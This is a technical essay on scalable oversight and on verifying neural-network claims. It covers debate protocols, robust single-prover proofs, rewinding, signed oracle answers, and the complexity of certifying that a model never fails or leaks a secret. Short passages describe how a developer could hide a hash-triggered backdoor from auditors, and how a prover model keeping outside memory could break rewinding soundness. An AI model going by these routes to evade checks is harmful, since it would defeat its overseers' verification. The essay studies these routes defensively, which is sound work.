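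After 36 rounds, the provers disagree about a single step of the hash chain, and the verifier runs that step. If the step includes an oracle query, the verifier makes the query itself. The opponent cannot defeat an honest first prover, because every half the opponent might pick is true. The game doesn't need a formula for the oracle, so it relativizes. It also defeats the prover that changes one answer in 1,000, since the opponent can point to that answer.

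The 2018 paper proved that a polynomial-time verifier can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE by debate between provers with unlimited computing power, and this result relativizes. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras later introduced *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the provers run in polynomial time, as AI models must.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate requires two models with the right incentives and equal abilities, one of which must tell the truth. The 2018 paper itself says that this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) adds that people need oversight most when they don't know whether they can trust any model.

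In the halving game, a truthful opponent can find the lie by running the computation, but many arguments don't allow this. Suppose a debater defends a false conclusion with 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is wrong, and finding the wrong step would take more computing power than either debater has. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false and still lose because it can't say where the argument fails. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

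*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) mentions prover–estimator debate, proposed in 2025, as a response to this problem. One debater divides a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each of them is to be true. The first debater must then show that one of the estimates is wrong, so the second doesn't have to locate the flaw. The guarantee requires a form of stability, in which small errors in the estimates don't change the overall answer much.

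### A single prover

Chen, Kalai and Xi use a related condition to avoid needing the second prover. They call a computation *ε-robust* if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. Suppose a contract passes if the lawyer approves at least 900 of its 1,000 clauses, and the lawyer would approve only 800. To claim that the contract passes, a prover has to misreport at least 100 answers. A verifier that asks the lawyer about 50 random clauses misses every misreported answer with a probability of about 0.9^50, or 0.5%.

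A spot check isn't enough for a computation that makes millions of queries, because the verifier can't read the whole list of answers. The prover therefore uses an interactive proof of proximity to show that some list of queries and answers leads to the claimed output. The verifier checks a few entries in the list by sending those queries to the oracle.

If a query depends on earlier answers, a cheating prover could also give the right answer to a query that the computation would never make. Chen, Kalai and Xi group the queries into levels, so that each query depends only on answers from earlier levels. The prover first sends checksums for every level, and the two parties then work back to the first level, where the queries depend only on the input and GKR can check them.

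With d levels, the verifier makes about d/ε queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. Its running time also includes a term that grows with the product of ε, the number of queries in the computation and the circuit's depth. For a million queries and ε = 1%, this term is 10,000 steps per layer. A version with a Merkle tree removes the term and needs only about 1/ε queries, but it is an argument, meaning it is sound only against computationally bounded provers.

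Another of their protocols, also an argument, makes no assumption about the computation but requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial. For example, the oracle could be O(x) = x² modulo 97 and the questions 1 and 3. The polynomial G(u) = 1 + 2u gives the questions at u = 0 and u = 1, so the correct answers are the values of O(G(u)) = 1 + 4u + 4u² at those points. The prover commits to G and to a polynomial F of degree at most 2 that gives its answers, and proves that the computation produces the claimed output with these questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random u and checks with a single query that F(u) = O(G(u)). If the prover has changed an answer, F differs from the correct polynomial and agrees with it at no more than two of the 97 points.

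A database can become such an oracle through its multilinear extension, but someone the verifier trusts must compute the extension's values, each of which depends on every entry in the database. The method doesn't extend to human judgement, because a lawyer, for example, can't answer a question at the point u = 5.

Robustness is a more natural assumption for human judgement. Chen, Kalai and Xi argue that because people make mistakes, an output isn't worth much if it depends on every single answer. They suggest adding redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer. But this doesn't help with every task. Suppose a contract is sound only if all 1,000 of its clauses are. If 100 lawyers judge each clause, a prover can hide one bad clause by changing about 50 of the 100,000 answers, so ε is at most about 0.05%. The verifier then needs about 2,000 queries, while asking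 one lawyer about every clause would take only 1,000.

### Rewinding the prover or signing the answers

These single-prover protocols also require much more work from the verifier than debate does. Guan and colleagues reduce this work by letting the verifier *rewind* the prover, which is possible if the prover is an AI model running on the verifier's own computer. The prover computes a long message but doesn't send it. The verifier asks for one entry, restores the model to its earlier state, and asks for another. The model has no memory of the other questions, so it can't adapt its answers to them. Rewinding therefore serves as a commitment without any cryptography.

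After reading the circuit once in advance, the verifier needs about 1/ε queries, and its running time no longer depends on the circuit's size or depth. The protocol is sound against provers with unlimited computing power, but only if they can't store anything that survives the rewinding, so a model that could write to an outside file might break it.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on robust circuits with up to 2^26 (about 67 million) oracle gates. The oracle was a small classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The verifier made about 76 queries, with a soundness error of 2^−40. It was faster than running the circuit directly only above about seven million oracle gates, and at the largest size it took an eighth of the time. Each query in this test took little time. If each one required an expert's time, making fewer queries would matter far more than the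 verifier's running time.

Chiesa and colleagues instead change the oracle so that its operator digitally signs every answer. The prover then shows that it holds correctly signed answers to all the questions in the computation. This works for every computation with an oracle, robust or not, because a cheating prover can't sign a false answer. The verifier has to trust the operator, however. The method saves the verifier time, but the lawyer would still have to answer and sign all 1,000 questions, since a model that predicts the answers can't produce the signatures.

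Signatures also allow private data. A drug company might want to prove to a partner that a secret molecule passes a laboratory test, but the partner would need the molecule to order its own test. Chiesa and colleagues prove that, without signatures or some other help, no protocol can keep such data secret for all computations with an oracle, even if the verifier takes longer than the computation.

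| Approach | What it assumes | Verifier's queries to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (halving game) | One prover is honest and can find the lie | At most 1 |
| Single prover, robust computation | Changing a fraction ε of the answers doesn't change the output | About d/ε, or 1/ε with cryptography |
| Single prover, low-degree oracle | The oracle is a low-degree polynomial, and the prover has bounded computing power | 1 |
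| Rewinding | The computation is robust, and the prover keeps no outside memory | About 1/ε |
| Signed answers | The signer is trustworthy, and the prover has bounded computing power | None needed to check signed answers |

These results all enlarge the class of computations that a fast verifier can check. Even with a second prover or a robust computation, though, each claim is about a single input, such as one starting string for the hash chain or one contract for the lawyer.

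## Why is a claim about every input harder than a claim about one?

A universal claim about a fixed network N is that P(N(x)) holds for every x in X, where X is a set of permitted inputs and P is a property that a program can test on an output. For the three-input network from the beginning, X is {0, 1}³ and P(y) means that y is at most 10. The eight outputs are 0, 5, 2, 1, 5, 10, 5 and 4, so eight evaluations are enough to prove the claim.

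Each additional binary input doubles the number of evaluations needed to try every case, so 300 inputs would require about 10^90. For some networks, there are methods that avoid trying every case. But a method that was fast and correct for every network would also solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which few researchers think possible.

### Defining the property and the network

To make "This model never gives harmful instructions" a universal claim in this sense, someone has to define P by writing a program that takes a reply and decides whether it is harmful. The claim then covers only the harm that this program detects.

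Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, study a narrower property, that a language model never reveals a secret. Their P uses a program called a judge, which can count paraphrases, translations and encodings of the secret as leaks if it can decode them. The claim doesn't cover leaks that no efficient program can recognise. A judge that is given only the reply also counts it as a leak when the model repeats a secret the user typed in, so X has to exclude prompts that contain the secret.

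Defining P is a separate problem from proving that it holds for every input, because a client who wants proof that a single reply is harmless needs the same P. Once P is defined, the prover can add gates that compute P to the network's circuit and prove that the extended circuit outputs "yes" on that input. A claim about every input can be hard to prove even when P is as simple as "the output is 0".

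The claim must also define N exactly. Feng and Stiller planted secrets in two Qwen3 models and tested 48 combinations of a secret and a model version, running all 4,096 prompts in a set on each. They found that 31 combinations leaked the secret when the prompts were run in batches of eight, but only 30 did when the prompts were run one at a time. For one combination, then, the truth of "no prompt in this set reveals the secret" depended on how the prompts were run.

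### Refuting the claim takes one input

If a universal claim is false, at least one permitted input fails. Anyone who finds such an input can publish it, and others can run the network on it and see the failure. If the network is too large for them to run, GKR can certify the run. If the weights are secret, their owner can use a system like FlashProve to certify it.

In general, no single input can prove a claim about every input. A good output on one input is also consistent with a false claim that fails on other inputs. In Feng and Stiller's experiment, 256 prompts chosen at random from the 4,096 would be expected to miss every leak in 41% of the 30 leaking combinations. If only one prompt leaks, a tester must try 3,892 of the 4,096 to have a 95% chance of finding it. A tester who sees only whether each prompt leaks must try all of them before declaring the model safe.

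Feng and Stiller show that reading the weights can't always give an auditor a quicker proof. For models with deterministic outputs and a limit on prompt length, deciding whether a leaking prompt exists is *NP-complete*, meaning that the problem is in NP and that a polynomial-time program can translate every other problem in NP into it. Certifying that no prompt leaks is coNP-complete, which has the corresponding meaning for coNP. So unless NP = coNP, no system of short, quickly checkable certificates can cover every true claim that no prompt leaks.

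Random sampling weakens the asymmetry. Suppose the claim is that for every prompt, the model leaks with probability at most 1%. A single leaking run doesn't refute this, since it may be one of the permitted 1%. A critic has to show that more than 1% of the random seeds lead to a leak, which is a counting problem even for one known prompt. Feng and Stiller place exact certification of such claims in a class that is probably much larger than coNP. Repeated sampling makes a suspected prompt easy to check only if its leak probability is clearly above or below 1%.

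### Turning a formula into a network

The hardness proof starts from 3SAT, an NP-complete problem. A *3SAT formula* joins clauses with AND, and each clause joins three variables or negated variables with OR. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies the formula. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) translated such formulas into neural networks, and *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired errors in the proof.

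The networks use the activation function ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that NOT x is 1 − x. The clause "x₁ OR NOT x₂ OR x₃" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃).

If all three parts of the clause are false, the ReLU gives 1 and the clause equals 0. If at least one part is true, the ReLU's input is 0 or negative, so the ReLU gives 0 and the clause equals 1.

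For a formula with m clauses, the network's output is

ReLU(sum of the clause values − (m − 1)).

If every clause is true, the sum is m and the output is 1. Otherwise the sum is at most m − 1 and the output is 0.

The table works through a formula with three clauses for two assignments of (x₁, x₂, x₃).

| | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ OR NOT x₂ OR x₃ | 1 − ReLU(1 − 1 − 0 − 0) = 1 | 1 − ReLU(1 − 0 − 0 − 0) = 0 |
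| NOT x₁ OR x₂ OR x₃ | 1 − ReLU(1 − 0 − 1 − 0) = 1 | 1 − ReLU(1 − 1 − 1 − 0) = 1 |
| NOT x₁ OR NOT x₂ OR NOT x₃ | 1 − ReLU(1 − 0 − 0 − 1) = 1 | 1 − ReLU(1 − 1 − 0 − 1) = 1 |
| Output | ReLU(3 − 2) = 1 | ReLU(2 − 2) = 0 |

The claim "the output is 0 on every Boolean input" is false for this network, because the output on (1, 1, 0) is not 0. For any formula, the claim is true exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. For example, negating some, all or none of three variables gives eight possible clauses. A formula that contains all eight is unsatisfiable, because each assignment makes exactly one of them false. The clause values then add up to 7 on every input, so the output is always ReLU(7 − 7) = 0.

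The translation takes little time and produces only m + 1 ReLUs. A program that quickly decided universal claims for all networks could therefore quickly decide 3SAT, and with it every problem in NP. Short certificates for all true universal claims would give short certificates for all unsatisfiable formulas, which would imply NP = coNP. The interactive proofs of 1989 can establish without such a certificate that a formula is unsatisfiable, but their provers take exponential time.

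### Inputs between 0 and 1

The translation fails for the many networks that accept fractions as inputs. If every variable is 1/2, so is every negated variable, and the three parts of each clause add up to 3/2. Every clause then has the value 1, and the network outputs 1 even for the unsatisfiable formula with eight clauses.

Katz and colleagues tried to exclude such inputs by computing ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for each variable, where ε is a small constant. They intended the result to stay between 0 and ε only when x is close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange point out that the result is also 0 at x = 2ε. With ε = 0.1, it is 0 for every x from 0.1 to 0.9, so the test excludes nothing.

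Sälzer and Lange instead use ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2), the distance between x and 1/2, which for x between 0 and 1 equals 1/2 only at 0 and 1. For a formula with n variables, they add these distances and subtract a penalty for each clause, ReLU(1 − the sum of its three parts). The output reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every penalty is 0. The claim "for all inputs between 0 and 1, the output is less than n/2" is therefore true exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. For the formula in the table, the input (1, 1, 0) gives 3/2, which refutes the claim, while (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) gives 0.

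The problem is hard even for this simple network, which has one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) extends the result to any input region that contains an open set, however small. For networks of this shape, proving that the output never exceeds a threshold on such a region is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in coNP.

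A failing input with fractions might also have too many digits to write down, which Katz and colleagues hadn't ruled out. Sälzer and Lange's witness is instead a list of the active ReLUs, the ones that pass their number on unchanged. For a fixed list, the network is a linear function, and linear programming (a standard method for optimising linear functions under linear constraints) can quickly find a failing input that fits the list, if there is one. A network with k ReLUs has at most 2^k such lists, so if k is small, a program can try them all and settle the universal claim.

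### How the difficulty depends on the network

A claim isn't hard to check just because it covers infinitely many inputs. A network without activation functions computes a linear function plus a constant, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that linear programs can then answer the usual questions about all its inputs in polynomial time. For example, if each variable is between 0 and 1, 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ is largest when the variables with positive weights are 1 and the others are 0, which gives 4. The same method works for a million variables.

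ReLUs divide a network's input space into regions, and the network is linear within each one. For a network with d inputs and ℓ layers, counting the output layer, and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, going through all the regions takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, ignoring a polynomial factor. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons, that is 10^4 steps for two inputs and 10^20 for ten. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that no method can do much better in general, assuming that 3SAT takes exponential time.

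Checking a claim about every input can still be hard when the network takes only one number as input, if the number of layers can grow. A layer with two ReLUs can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half, so 30 such layers can divide it into about a billion pieces.

A controller may apply the same network repeatedly, each time to the network's previous output. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) show in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that four neurons per layer are enough for such a system to simulate any computer program. One number stores the part of the program's memory to the left of its current position, and another stores the program's state and the rest of the memory. Each bit is written as a base-4 digit, 3 for 1 and 1 for 0, so the bits 1, 0, 1 become 0.313. A few ReLUs can read the first digit because numbers whose first digit is 1 are at most 1/2 and numbers whose first digit is 3 are at least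 3/4.

Proving that the system never enters a forbidden region can therefore require proving that a program never halts. If the number of repetitions is unlimited, no algorithm can decide for every network whether the system enters the region. If the limit is polynomial in the size of the network, deciding whether the system can enter the region is NP-complete.

For networks with smooth activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh, which use exponentials, researchers don't know whether any algorithm can decide universal claims exactly. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) shows that this question is equivalent to an open problem in logic about the real numbers with exponentiation. Bournez and colleagues show that if a small tolerance is allowed around the forbidden outputs, deciding whether a failing input exists is NP-complete for both functions,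 for networks with six neurons per layer.

Rounding weights and inputs to a fixed number of bits, as Sable does, leaves only finitely many inputs. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that deciding whether a failing input exists is still NP-complete if linear inequalities describe the inputs and outputs.

*Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) found a harder case and attributed the extra difficulty to rounding. Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to properties that refer to individual bits, but their results show that it also requires a bit width that is part of the problem's input. A width of a million bits takes only seven digits to write, so the numbers can be exponentially longer than the description of the problem. If the network's bit width is fixed, properties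 of individual bits don't raise the complexity.

Most language models are transformers. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformers that read a text and accept or reject it. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether such a model accepts at least one text. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that certificates and checks may be exponentially long.

| Limit on the text or the arithmetic | Complexity |
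|---|---|
| Text length, at most polynomial in the size of the problem | NP-complete |
| Text length, which may be exponential in the size of the problem | NEXPTIME-complete |
| No length limit, fixed number of bits | Decidable, but at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME |
| No length limit, with the number of bits growing as the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |

*The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves undecidability for an even simpler model, which has no information about the order of the tokens. Even a witness can be too long to write down. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other. They find that the shortest text such a model accepts can have about 2^(2^N) symbols, where N measures the size of the model. Ignoring constants, N = 10 gives about 10^308 symbols.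 Their hardness result doesn't depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

Feng and Stiller also found a boundary between easy and hard cases. In one type of simplified transformer, each position first combines information from a short window of nearby tokens, and a single attention head then takes a weighted average over the whole text. A polynomial-time algorithm can certify this model for all texts of a given length because it can build the worst text one token at a time. With two layers that each attend to the whole text, certification is coNP-complete, even with one head per layer.

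### How many prompts there are

Deployed language models have a context length limit, so the number of possible prompts is finite. With a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, there are 151,936^10 prompts of exactly ten tokens, or about 10^51.8, which is roughly the number of settings of 172 binary inputs. Trying them all at a billion prompts per second would take about 2 × 10^35 years. The 16 million requests that one FlashProve commitment can cover would include at most one in 4 × 10^44 of these prompts.

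Ten tokens is a short sentence. There are about 10^84,900 possible prompts of 16,384 tokens, the length of the longest text that Sable proved. Testing every prompt is realistic only for a restricted set, such as Feng and Stiller's 4,096 prompts, which they built from eight options for each of four parts of a request.

### What worst-case results say about one network

A hardness result rules out a method that is fast and correct for every network of some kind. It doesn't show that a particular trained network is hard to certify, because that network may have a short proof that depends on its own weights.

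Katz and colleagues tested their program on 45 networks that compute collision-avoidance advice for aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which allows up to 2^300 lists of active ReLUs. The program still proved several universal claims, such as that a network always outputs "no conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. It could ignore many of the ReLUs during its search. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, but they show that the worst case doesn't always occur in practice.

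*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) tests mathematically whether slightly changing the carefully chosen weights of the hard networks would make the networks easy to verify. It adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1/2,048 to every weight. The original weights lie between −1 and 1.

Soltanalian starts from formulas that are either satisfiable or so far from it that every assignment makes at least a tenth of the clauses false. Telling these two kinds apart is already NP-hard. The gap between the corresponding networks' largest outputs grows in proportion to the number of clauses, m. The effect of the noise grows at the same rate but is smaller, so it changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). Therefore, no exact method can have a polynomial expected running time on all such noisy networks unless randomised algorithms can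 solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

The networks are still worst-case constructions before the noise is added. Soltanalian notes that the theorem doesn't predict how long verification takes for networks trained on real data. The theorem also doesn't rule out fast methods when a network has few inputs, when few of its ReLUs can switch between active and inactive, when its output only rises as its inputs rise, or when training has left a wide margin around the threshold.

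These exceptions help less when the verifier doesn't trust the network's developer, who may choose the weights to make failures hard to find. A developer could build a hash function into a network and make it misbehave only when the hash of the prompt equals a stored value. Someone who reads the weights might find the stored value, but would have to reverse the hash function to find a prompt that triggers the misbehavior. Feng and Stiller cite stronger results of this kind, including a 2022 proof by Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues that, under cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant a backdoor in a classifier that no efficient test can detect.

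## What would a prover have to pay to certify every input?

In an interactive proof, the verifier does little more work to check a claim about every input than to check a claim about one. The prover's work is the obstacle, because a prover that simply extends GKR has to evaluate the network on every permitted input. No prover can run in polynomial time for every network, even with a helpful hint, unless widely held beliefs about computation are wrong. For particular claims, though, a prover can save a great deal of work by starting from the result of a good search algorithm.

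### From k inputs to all of them

Suppose a client wants to check a network's outputs on k inputs. The client and prover can treat the k runs as one circuit, with k copies of the network side by side, instead of running GKR k times. Each gate's label then needs log k extra bits to identify its copy, so doubling k adds only one round of sumcheck per layer.

Thaler's version of GKR for repeated circuits handles k copies of a circuit with S gates and d layers. The verifier's preparation takes time proportional to S, and the length of the conversation is proportional to d log(kS). The prover's time is proportional to kS + S log S, because the prover has to compute the gate values in every copy.

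Covering every input in {0, 1}ⁿ takes k = 2ⁿ copies. Each copy includes gates that output 1 if the property P holds and 0 if it doesn't. A tree of multiplications combines these results, so the final output is 1 only if P holds for every input. The tree adds n layers.

The verifier must also evaluate the extension of the circuit's input, which is now a table with 2ⁿ rows. It would have to read an arbitrary list of inputs in full, but a list of all inputs follows a simple pattern. For the three-input network from the beginning, the table has eight rows of four entries, counting the added zero. The row with label (a₁, a₂, a₃) contains a₁, a₂, a₃ and 0, so the extension at position (j₁, j₂) in that row is

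a₁(1 − j₁)(1 − j₂) + a₂(1 − j₁)j₂ + a₃j₁(1 − j₂).

With n inputs the formula has n terms, and the verifier's total time is polynomial in n and S.

The table shows the resources needed for a network with 16 layers of 65,536 gates, or about a million gates in all. The last column assumes a computer that evaluates 10^12 gates per second and leaves out the extra work of proving.

| Binary inputs | Rounds of sumcheck | Gates the prover evaluates | Time to evaluate them |
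|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 1,300 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1 second |
| 40 | About 2,200 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 13 days |
| 100 | About 7,300 | 1.3 × 10^36 | 4 × 10^16 years |

With 100 inputs and the prime 2^61 − 1, the soundness error is about 10^−14. A laptop could do the verifier's work in all three conversations. The prover's work is easy for 20 inputs, requires a lot of computation for 40, and would take about three million times the age of the universe for 100.

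This protocol is still doubly efficient by Chen and colleagues' definition, which limits the prover's running time only relative to that of the original computation. Here that computation is a brute-force search through all inputs. A prover that takes ten times as long as the search satisfies the definition, but nobody can run it if the search is infeasible.

### Why a prover can't just send zeros

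Sumcheck can also handle a universal claim directly. The two parties write down a polynomial v that equals 1 at every failing input and 0 at every other, and the prover shows that v sums to 0 over all inputs. A prover that already knew the claim was true would know this total, but that might not let it skip the long sums.

No three-bit input satisfies the condition "x₁ AND NOT x₁ AND x₂". The usual translation gives the polynomial v = x₁(1 − x₁)x₂, which is 0 at all eight 0/1 points but isn't the zero polynomial. In the first round, the honest prover replaces x₁ by t and adds up the four terms for the 0/1 values of x₂ and x₃, which gives 2t − 2t². This is 0 at both t = 0 and t = 1, as it should be.

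A prover that sent the polynomial 0 instead would pass this check and could keep sending 0 in the later rounds. But if the verifier's random values are 5, 7 and 10, the verifier computes v(5, 7, 10) = 5 · (−4) · 7 = −140 at the end, which is 54 modulo 97. The prover's last value was 0, so the verifier rejects the claim even though it is true.

With an oracle for NP problems, the prover could immediately determine that no failing input exists. But it must also compute the sumcheck messages, each of which is a sum over all settings of the remaining variables. An oracle that counts solutions would let the prover compute these sums. Counting solutions is generally thought to be much harder than deciding whether one exists.

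The exponents in v cause the difficulty. If a polynomial has degree at most one in each variable, setting a variable to 1/2 gives the average of the polynomial's values with that variable set to 0 and to 1. Its sum over all 0/1 points is therefore 2ⁿ times its value at (1/2, …, 1/2), which the verifier can compute without a prover. For the earlier example x₁x₂ + 2x₂x₃, this gives 8 × 3/4 = 6, the correct sum. For v it gives 8 × 1/8 = 1, which is wrong because v contains the term x₁².

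The multilinear extension of v's table of values has no such terms. It is the zero polynomial whenever a universal claim is true, as in this example. If the claim is false, the extension is nonzero at almost every point, so its value at one random point would show whether the claim is true, with error probability at most n/|F|. But that value depends on the whole table. An exercise in Thaler's book is to show that anyone who can compute it quickly from a formula can also quickly decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

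### Polynomial-time provers, with and without a hint

A different protocol might let the prover avoid these sums. Suppose one had a polynomial-time prover for every true universal claim. Anyone could run both the prover and the verifier on one computer. If the claim is true, the simulated verifier accepts. If it is false, the simulated verifier rejects with high probability, because it must do so against every prover strategy, including this one.

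This would be a fast randomised algorithm for a coNP-complete problem. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues (2024) note in *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* that such a prover would put all of NP in *BPP*, the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error. Most researchers believe that BPP does not contain all of NP.

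A developer might know something about a network that outsiders don't, such as how it was built or the result of a search that took months. Suppose, then, that the prover starts with a hint whose length is polynomial in the size of the network, and that every true claim has a hint that works. The prover and the verifier, here Merlin and Arthur, could replace the whole conversation as follows:

1. Merlin sends Arthur the hint.
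2. Arthur runs the prover's program with this hint and plays the verifier against it, using new random coins.
3. Arthur accepts if the simulated verifier accepts.

If the claim is true, Merlin can send a hint that works. If it is false, the prover's program with any string Merlin sends is one possible cheating prover, so Arthur accepts with probability at most the soundness error.

*MA* is the class of problems with proofs in which Merlin sends one message and Arthur checks it in polynomial time using random coins. It differs from NP only in allowing a randomized check. If every true universal claim had such a proof, MA would contain coNP.

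Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos showed in 1987 that if every problem in coNP had an interactive proof with a fixed number of messages, the *polynomial hierarchy* would collapse to its second level. Its first level consists of NP, whose claims have the form "there is a y such that…", and coNP, whose claims have the form "for every y…". Claims at the second level combine the two, as in "there are weights such that, for every input, the network has property P". Each further level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every". A collapse to the second level would mean that every claim at a higher level could be rewritten with only two alternating quantifiers, and few researchers expect this.

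Both conclusions also hold for arguments, because the prover that Arthur simulates runs in polynomial time, and an argument must be sound against such provers. The version with a hint, however, requires soundness against provers that start with an arbitrary string of polynomial length. Otherwise, Merlin's string might contain two inputs that a fixed hash function maps to the same value, even though nobody knows how to find such a pair. If the security analysis treats the hash function as random, Arthur can generate its outputs himself after he receives the hint. The same limit applies to protocols with several cooperating provers, since Arthur can simulate all of them.

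Like the hardness results for networks, this limit applies only to methods that work for every claim.

### A second prover that disagrees

Debate seems to offer a way to avoid the prover's computation. One prover defends the claim that every input has property P, and an opponent tries to refute it by naming an input that fails. The verifier runs the network on that input or checks someone else's GKR proof of the run. If the claim is true, the defender doesn't have to compute anything, because no input the opponent names will fail.

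But when the claim is false, the opponent has to find a failing input. In the halving game for the hash chain, an honest opponent can locate the lie by running the chain. Here, the corresponding computation is a search through all 2ⁿ inputs. If a polynomial-time opponent succeeded for every network with a failing input, NP would be contained in BPP, just as it would be with the polynomial-time prover.

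If the opponent names no input, the verifier learns only that the opponent's search found nothing. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed. The defender may also know more than the opponent. For example, a developer who has hidden a trigger behind a hash function could win the debate while defending a false claim.

### Half the exponent in one message

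The limits above do not rule out proofs that take exponential time to check but far less time than brute force. Williams (2016), in *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur*, found such a proof for counting the inputs that satisfy a condition. Merlin, the prover, sends one message, and both its length and Arthur's checking time are about 2^(n/2), ignoring polynomial factors. This proof can certify a claim about every input by showing that the number of failing inputs is 0.

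The method splits the variables into two halves. Each setting of the first half has some number of failing settings of the second half. Merlin sends one single-variable polynomial whose values include all of these counts, and Arthur tests it at a random point.

Suppose there are four variables, and an input fails if x₁ and x₃ are both 1 or if x₂ and x₄ are both 1. The corresponding polynomial is

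C = x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ − x₁x₂x₃x₄.

Summing this over the four settings of x₃ and x₄ gives 2x₁ + 2x₂ − x₁x₂. The count is 0, 2, 2 and 3 when (x₁, x₂) is 00, 01, 10 and 11, respectively.

We number these four settings from 0 to 3. Interpolation gives two polynomials of degree 3, Ψ₁ and Ψ₂, that convert each number y to its two bits. At y = 0, 1, 2, 3, Ψ₁ takes the values 0, 0, 1, 1 and Ψ₂ the values 0, 1, 0, 1. Substituting Ψ₁(y) for x₁ and Ψ₂(y) for x₂ in the expression for the counts gives a polynomial R(y) of degree at most 6. Merlin sends the coefficients of R.

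Suppose Arthur picks y = 5, where Ψ₁ is −10 and Ψ₂ is 25. He sums C(−10, 25, x₃, x₄) over the four settings of x₃ and x₄, which gives 0 + 25 − 10 + 265 = 280, and checks that Merlin's polynomial has the same value at 5. He then evaluates Merlin's polynomial at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and adds the results to get 0 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 failing inputs. If Merlin had sent a different polynomial of degree at most 6, it would agree with R at no more than six points of the field.

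Arthur has added four terms and four values instead of going through all 16 inputs. With 40 variables, each of these sums has about a million terms. With 100 variables, each has about 10^15 terms, and Merlin's message takes up at least 14 petabytes.

The protocol reduces only Arthur's work. Merlin can find R by computing its value at about d × 2^(n/2) points, where d is the degree of C. Each value is a sum of 2^(n/2) terms, so this takes about d × 2ⁿ evaluations of C.

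More rounds shorten the messages. Williams shows that with c rounds, the communication and the verifier's time fall to about 2^(n/(c+1)), ignoring polynomial factors. For n = 100 variables and four rounds, that is about a million. With one variable per round, the protocol becomes ordinary sumcheck.

The method applies to Boolean circuits whose depth grows more slowly than n. In a deeper circuit, repeated multiplication could raise the degree so much that Merlin's polynomial would be too long. A network that computes with fixed-width integers qualifies if it has few layers compared with its number of inputs, because a shallow circuit can add many integers.

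Arthur saves time only because he tests Merlin's polynomial at a random point. Without randomness, he could test it at more points than its degree, but that would take about 2^(n/2) tests of about 2^(n/2) steps each, which brings the total back to about 2ⁿ steps.

Marco Carmosino and colleagues had proposed that this is unavoidable. Their *nondeterministic strong exponential time hypothesis* states that, for formulas with n variables and at most k variables per clause, certificates of unsatisfiability that a deterministic algorithm can check offer no substantial saving over trying all 2ⁿ assignments as k grows. Williams's protocol refuted their versions of the hypothesis for verifiers that toss coins, but the deterministic version remained unrefuted until 2026.

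### The exponential time hypothesis falls

The better-known *exponential time hypothesis* states that 3SAT on n variables takes at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε > 0. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) credits two preprints with refuting this hypothesis, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic's model Claude. According to *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026), an algorithm can solve 3SAT in time 2^O(n/√log n) if the number of clauses is proportional to n.

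This also refutes the hypothesis of Carmosino and colleagues. For any fixed k and any ε > 0, a standard method splits a formula with k variables per clause into at most 2^(εn) formulas, each with a number of clauses proportional to n. Each of these can be translated into a 3SAT formula whose number of variables is also proportional to n. Solving them all takes about 2^(εn) steps. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the running time is eventually below 2^(δn) for any fixed δ > 0. For such formulas, the algorithm is also faster than Williams's proof and needs no prover.

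The result is much less useful for claims about neural networks, because the new bound depends on the total number of variables, and the usual translation of a network into a 3SAT formula introduces a variable for every gate. For a network with 100 binary inputs and a million gates, the bound is about 2^224,000 steps, ignoring constants, while trying every input takes only 2^100 runs of the network.

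*Monotone Local Search* describes a similar problem for finding connected sets of points in a graph. A natural encoding of connectedness uses about n log n variables, enough to cancel the saving.

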